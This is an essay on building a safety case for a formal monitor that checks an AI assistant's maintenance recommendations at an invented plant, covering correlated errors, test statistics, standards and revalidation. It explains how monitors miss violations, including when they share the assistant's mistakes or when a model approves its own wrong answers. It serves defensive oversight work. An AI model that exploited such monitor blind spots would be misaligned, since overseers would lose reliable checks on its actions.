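Investigators can use a good log to establish afterwards whether the monitor worked. Before relying on the monitor, a plant needs a safety case arguing that it will work, with a main claim specific enough for evidence to refute. For the invented plant, the claim could be that fewer than one in 1,000 of the assistant's recommendations will break a rule and still be carried out. The calculations below assume that supervisors accept every recommendation that arrives without an alert. This is pessimistic, but a plant that expected supervisors to catch violations the monitor missed would need evidence for that too.

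### Six premises

The claim rests on six premises, and a violation can get through if any of them is false.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are the right ones | A hazard analysis that lists how bad advice could cause harm, with a safeguard for each case | Nobody wrote a rule about a cooling line that serves both trains |
| The formulas express the rules | An expert's answers on test cases, including the exceptions | The 72-hour clock restarts after a repair that did not work |
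| The labeller reads events correctly | Error rates for each label on the plant's own text and records | "The standby pump" becomes the wrong train |
| The monitor computes correctly | A proof or exhaustive test of the rule logic, and tests of the finished software | The server's clock is an hour slow after the change to summer time |
| Alerts arrive in time | The delay from recommendation to display, measured on the busiest days | The alert is still in a queue when the crew isolates the pump |
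| People respond | Drills, and records of what supervisors did after real alerts | The supervisor reads the alert and approves the work anyway |

Brat and Pai recommend similar evidence for monitors in aircraft. Engineers should derive the monitor's requirements from system requirements that domain experts have validated, and should include the results of the safety analysis. They should also be able to trace every requirement to the code and all the code back to a requirement, to confirm that the monitor does what they intended and nothing else. Brat and Pai say little about how people respond, because their design switches to a backup automatically.

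Some of these failures affect a whole class of violations. If nobody wrote the rule about the cooling line, the monitor will miss every violation of it, however good the labeller is. Labelling errors and late alerts affect only some cases, so an engineer can measure how often they happen. C-Trace missed more violations as its labels got worse. For the fourth premise, TRAC's soundness proof covers the algorithm, but the programmer may have made a mistake in the code.

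Even when a good monitor reports a violation, people may fail to stop it. Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of violations and supervisors stop 80 per cent of those it reports. Together they stop 72 per cent of violations. If 0.5 per cent of recommendations break a rule, then 0.14 per cent of all recommendations break a rule and still go ahead, so the plant's claim is false. Raising the detection rate to 99 per cent would reduce that figure to slightly more than 0.10 per cent, while raising the share of reported violations that supervisors stop to 95 per cent instead would reduce it to 0.07 per cent.

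Groups of AI agents also fail to act on evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs. In 72 per cent, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and agents are not supervisors, so these percentages do not apply to a control room. But they are a good reason for a plant to count the violations people stopped as well as the alerts the monitor sent.

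### When the monitor shares the assistant's mistakes

Leaving people's responses aside, a monitor that misses 10 per cent of violations lets this share of recommendations pass unnoticed:

`0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 0.05%`

If an assistant makes 2,000 recommendations a month and 10 of them break a rule, a monitor that misses 10 per cent of violations will miss an average of one a month. This estimate is correct only if the 10 per cent miss rate applies to the violations this assistant produces. Engineers often measure the rate on violations they wrote themselves, which may be easier to catch.

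Suppose the assistant often proposes work on train B because the maintenance log wrongly lists train A as available. A monitor that reads the same log will miss every one of these proposals. If they make up five-ninths of the assistant's violations and the monitor misses 10 per cent of the rest, its real miss rate is:

`5/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 0.10 = 0.60`

The share that goes unnoticed is then 0.3 per cent, or six violations a month, and the plant's claim is false. The monitor would still miss only 10 per cent of the engineers' test violations.

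#### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method works best if the teams make unrelated mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer in more than 99 per cent of them.

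However, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 cases, a figure calculated from the paper's test statistic. On two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, leading people to make mistakes in the same places.

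Some supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two researchers called their statements inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent repeat with AI coding agents supports the original finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. At least two of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

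Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been less than one. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two labellers working from the same unclear definition of "available" could likewise fail together.

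#### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

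*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

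Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The models were right on 91 to 93 per cent of pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

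`n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)`

Here `n` is the number of judges and `ρ` is the average correlation between their errors. With `n` = 3 and `ρ` = 0.56, the result is 1.4. The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the majority is. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones therefore doubled the independent evidence, but a panel of only the three strongest judges was still more accurate.

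A second judge built in a different way may not catch the first judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks. Whether this is low depends on how often the models were wrong. If the overlap is the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two models with independent errors would overlap by about 5 per cent if each were wrong 10 per cent of the time, and by about 14 per cent if each were wrong 25 per cent of the time.

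None of these measurements comes from a safety-critical operation, so a plant cannot use them to estimate how correlated its own models' errors are. Still, given these results, anyone who multiplies two models' error rates should have to show that the errors are independent.

#### A model that checks its own work

The riskiest arrangement is to use the assistant's own model as the monitor. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six small models to check answers to questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0 per cent of their own wrong answers on average. After adjustment for each model's general leniency, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepts half of another model's errors would accept 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

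Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did little good, because the model made the same error or a compatible one in 79.0 per cent of cases. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model first identified a visible difference between the proposed answer and an alternative. It then looked for that difference without knowing which answer was the original. A similar check for the vibrating pump would be to ask which measurement distinguishes a worn bearing from loose bolts, and to send a technician to take it.

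A second source of data probably adds more independence than a second model vendor. If the monitor reads the position switches on train A's valves, a mistake in the maintenance log will no longer cause errors in both the assistant and the monitor. Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor be as independent of the monitored system as possible, and that engineers identify and manage any remaining dependencies. At the plant, these could include a shared language model, document collection, log or network, and an engineer who wrote both the assistant's instructions and the monitor's rules.

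### How much testing can show

Suppose the monitor has caught all of the last `n` violations. If its true miss rate were `p`, the probability of such a run would be `(1 − p)^n`. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below `p`, an engineer needs a run long enough that:

`(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05`

The table gives the length of run for three miss rates at a plant with ten violations a month.

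| To show that the miss rate is below | Violations needed, with no misses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 months |
| 1% | 299 | 30 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 years |

A single miss raises the number of violations needed for the 1 per cent target to about 473, which takes almost four years. Someone has to find the misses, because a violation that nobody notices looks the same as no violation. The calculation also assumes that past violations represent future ones. In 30 months the supplier will probably replace the assistant's model several times, so much of the evidence will be out of date before the test is finished.

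Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing alone cannot establish the reliability that the most critical software needs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. They could test two programs to a lower standard and multiply the failure rates, but only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

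#### Faster ways to collect evidence

Engineers can test the monitor by inserting known violations into a test copy of the trace. They can run 300 of these seeded faults in a day, and they know the correct result for each. But seeded faults may be easier to catch than real ones, especially if the people who wrote the rules also wrote the faults. The test is better if maintenance planners who have never seen the monitor's rules write the faults, and if it includes real near misses in the assistant's own words.

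Seeded faults also allow a rough estimate of how many real violations occurred:

`real violations ≈ real violations found × seeded faults / seeded faults found`

If the monitor finds 90 of 100 seeded faults and 9 real violations, the estimated total of real violations is 10. But if the monitor catches only 40 per cent of real violations because of shared errors, there were about 22. The estimate is too low because the seeded faults were easier to catch.

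A simulator can produce months of plant events, including rare ones such as both trains failing during a network fault. It is useful for testing the clock, the rule logic and the delay before an alert. But it contains only the failures its builders thought of, so passing a simulated test is weak evidence that the rules are the right ones.

In a silent trial, the monitor checks real recommendations but nobody in the control room sees its alerts. This tests the labeller on the text it will have to read in use. Since real violations are rare, an engineer should review the unflagged recommendations that are most likely to contain a miss. For example, if 60 recommendations mentioned train B while train A was out, the engineer can read them all in a day. A silent trial does not test how supervisors respond to alerts. The plant also needs a person who watches the hidden alerts and can intervene,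 because letting a crew disable both trains for the sake of the trial would be indefensible.

Testing each premise separately also saves time. An engineer can test the labeller on all recommendations, not just the violations, so the plant produces 300 examples in less than a week. A program can check a simple formula on every combination of inputs up to a fixed length. The engineer still needs real or seeded violations to find out whether the parts work together and whether the labeller does worse on forbidden proposals than on ordinary ones.

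### What the standards add

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns safety functions a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that the plant needs at most once a year, SIL 1 requires a probability of failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 each time, and each higher level is ten times stricter. A monitor that misses 10 per cent of violations seems to be on the edge of SIL 1.

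This comparison makes the monitor look better than it should, because it is meant for systems that face at most one demand a year, and the monitor faces ten violations a month. For more frequent demands, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The monitor misses one violation a month. Even if only one miss in ten were dangerous, its rate of dangerous failures would be about 14 times the SIL 1 limit.

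A low failure rate would not be enough, because software fails through design mistakes rather than wear. The standard therefore prescribes development and review methods that get stricter with each level. The current edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, so a language-model labeller would be hard to justify at those levels. The standard also specifies how independent the assessors must be. A different person may be enough at the lowest level, while the highest requires a different organisation.

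The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the third is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. IEC's draft of Part 1 introduces requirements on independence in assurance work, and its draft of Part 2 introduces requirements on common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components. Both are directly relevant to a monitor that shares a log or a model with the assistant.

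AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, is a better fit for the labeller. It guides developers through six stages, from defining the component's role in safety to deploying it, and provides a pattern for the argument at each stage. Developers must, for example, justify their data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The labeller's data must therefore include the nicknames, abbreviations and half-finished sentences that night-shift staff use. A plant that buys a general language model cannot document how the vendor trained it, so the plant must rely more on its own verification.

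UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, uses safety performance indicators to check the safety case after release. Each indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if there has been no accident.

Suppose the plant's safety case claims that the labeller identifies the right train 99 per cent of the time, and an engineer checks 300 recommendations a month. If the claim is true, about three errors a month would be normal. Eight or more would occur by chance in only about 1 per cent of months, so the plant could use eight as its threshold. Brat and Pai similarly suggest monitoring the assurance argument during operation, where possible.

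Standards specific to AI are less settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. It distinguishes safety functions that use AI from ordinary safety functions that guard an AI system. A monitor that applies formal rules to a language model's labels guards an AI system and also uses AI itself, so it needs the evidence for both cases.

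ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to extend this work. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* gives Part 2 a similar scope. ISO/IEC lists Part 3, a set of worked examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. In aviation, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on developing and certifying products that contain machine learning. The work has concentrated on models trained offline with labelled examples, so it largely excludes assistants built on general language models. The standard has been delayed before, so a developer should check whether a final edition exists before basing a safety case on it.

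### Credit for risk reduction, or only an extra layer

A plant can credit the monitor with risk reduction, which means relying on it when deciding whether the other safeguards are sufficient. For example, the plant might let one engineer review a proposal instead of two. Or it can treat the monitor as an extra layer and design its other safeguards as if the monitor did not exist.

Supporters of giving the monitor credit for reducing risk can point out that plants already take such credit for relief valves and automatic shutdown systems, based on tests and analysis. A formal check that train A is in service before work starts on train B is simpler than many of those systems. Brat and Pai include a measurable reduction in risk among the characteristics of a trusted monitor. Managers may also neglect a monitor that nothing depends on, whereas if it is assigned a failure rate, somebody has to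 keep measuring that rate.

The reasons against giving the monitor credit are the shared errors and slow tests described above, and the modest reductions in error that researchers have measured. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents write radiology records from simulated files, some of which contained a misleading statement, such as the wrong side of the body. With only basic permissions, 19.4 per cent of attempts contained a high-severity error. Eleven fixed rules reduced this to 16.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a language-model checker reduced it to 13.2 per cent, a clear improvement on 19.4 per cent.

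The safeguards reduced serious errors by a factor of about 1.5, whereas even the lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, requires a factor of at least 10. Between 64 and 68 per cent of the actions they blocked would not have caused a violation. The agents acted on their own in a simulation, so the figures are not estimates for a plant. They are still relevant because they come from medical work and measure the errors that remained despite the safeguards, which few studies do.

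Crediting a monitor with its test results can also make a plant less safe. Suppose 0.5 per cent of an assistant's recommendations violate a rule, and a second engineer catches half of these, leaving 0.25 per cent. The plant then replaces the engineer with a monitor that caught 90 per cent of violations in tests. If the monitor misses 60 per cent in use because it shares some of the assistant's errors, the remaining share rises to 0.30 per cent, while the managers believe it has fallen to 0.05 per cent.

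Any check that depends on a labeller reading free text or on a supervisor responding should by default be treated as an extra layer, with no credit for reducing risk. It is reasonable to give credit for a narrower function, such as an electronic permit system that reads the position switches on train A and blocks permits for work on train B while A is out. This check needs no language model, shares little with the assistant and doesn't wait for anyone to read an alert. Engineers can develop it under IEC 61508 like any other interlock. If they don't, a plausible ceiling is the risk reduction factor of 10 that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, allows for an ordinary control system.

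### Revalidation after an update

A safety case describes particular versions of the assistant, the monitor and the plant. When one of them changes, engineers have to find out which premises the change affects and retest them.

| Change | What may no longer be true | Test before relying on the monitor again |
|---|---|---|
| An amended rule | The formula expresses the rule | The expert's cases, with a reason for every changed result |
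| A new model in the assistant | The labeller understands its wording, and past violations represent future ones | Last month's requests sent to the new version, with an engineer checking a sample of the labels |
| A new model in the labeller | The measured error rates, and the labeller's independence from the assistant | The seeded faults and last year's trace, compared label by label |
| A new type of pump | The hazard analysis is complete, and the labeller knows the equipment's names | A review of the hazards, and new test sentences |
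| A new alert screen | People notice and understand alerts | A drill with supervisors |

The assistant is the easiest part to overlook, because an update to it leaves the monitor's code unchanged. If the new model writes "swap over to A first" where the old one wrote "isolate B", a labeller that was accurate last week may miss the proposal. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the monitor operates under the conditions engineers assumed for it, and the assistant's writing style is one of those conditions.

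An update to the labeller or the assistant can reset the plant's count towards 299 violations. If the plant has recorded 120 violations without a miss and then replaces the labeller, it can keep those 120 as evidence only if the new labeller also catches them when engineers replay the trace. If the assistant changed instead, replaying old text provides little evidence, and the plant should start the count again.

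A plant may not know that a model has changed. Eminovic and colleagues note that GPT-6.1 Sol had no dated version, so its provider could update the model under the same name. A plant should ask its suppliers for fixed versions and advance notice of changes, and should keep running its weekly test questions in case the notice does not arrive.

Full revalidation for every small change would discourage useful updates, including ones that fix known errors. A possible model for a compromise comes from US medical regulation, where the FDA lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. If the agency authorises it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. A plant could write a similar plan before an update arrives, setting out the tests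 and pass marks and naming the person who decides. The draft of Part 3 of IEC 61508 also adds requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work.

Researchers have paid little attention to whether AI systems stay valid over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems, and found only 14 that mainly concerned this question, compared with 105 on system behaviour. After a change, a plant should keep the previous version available and withdraw any credit that depends on the changed part until it has finished its own tests. If the monitor had replaced a second engineer's review, that engineer should review proposals again until the tests are complete.
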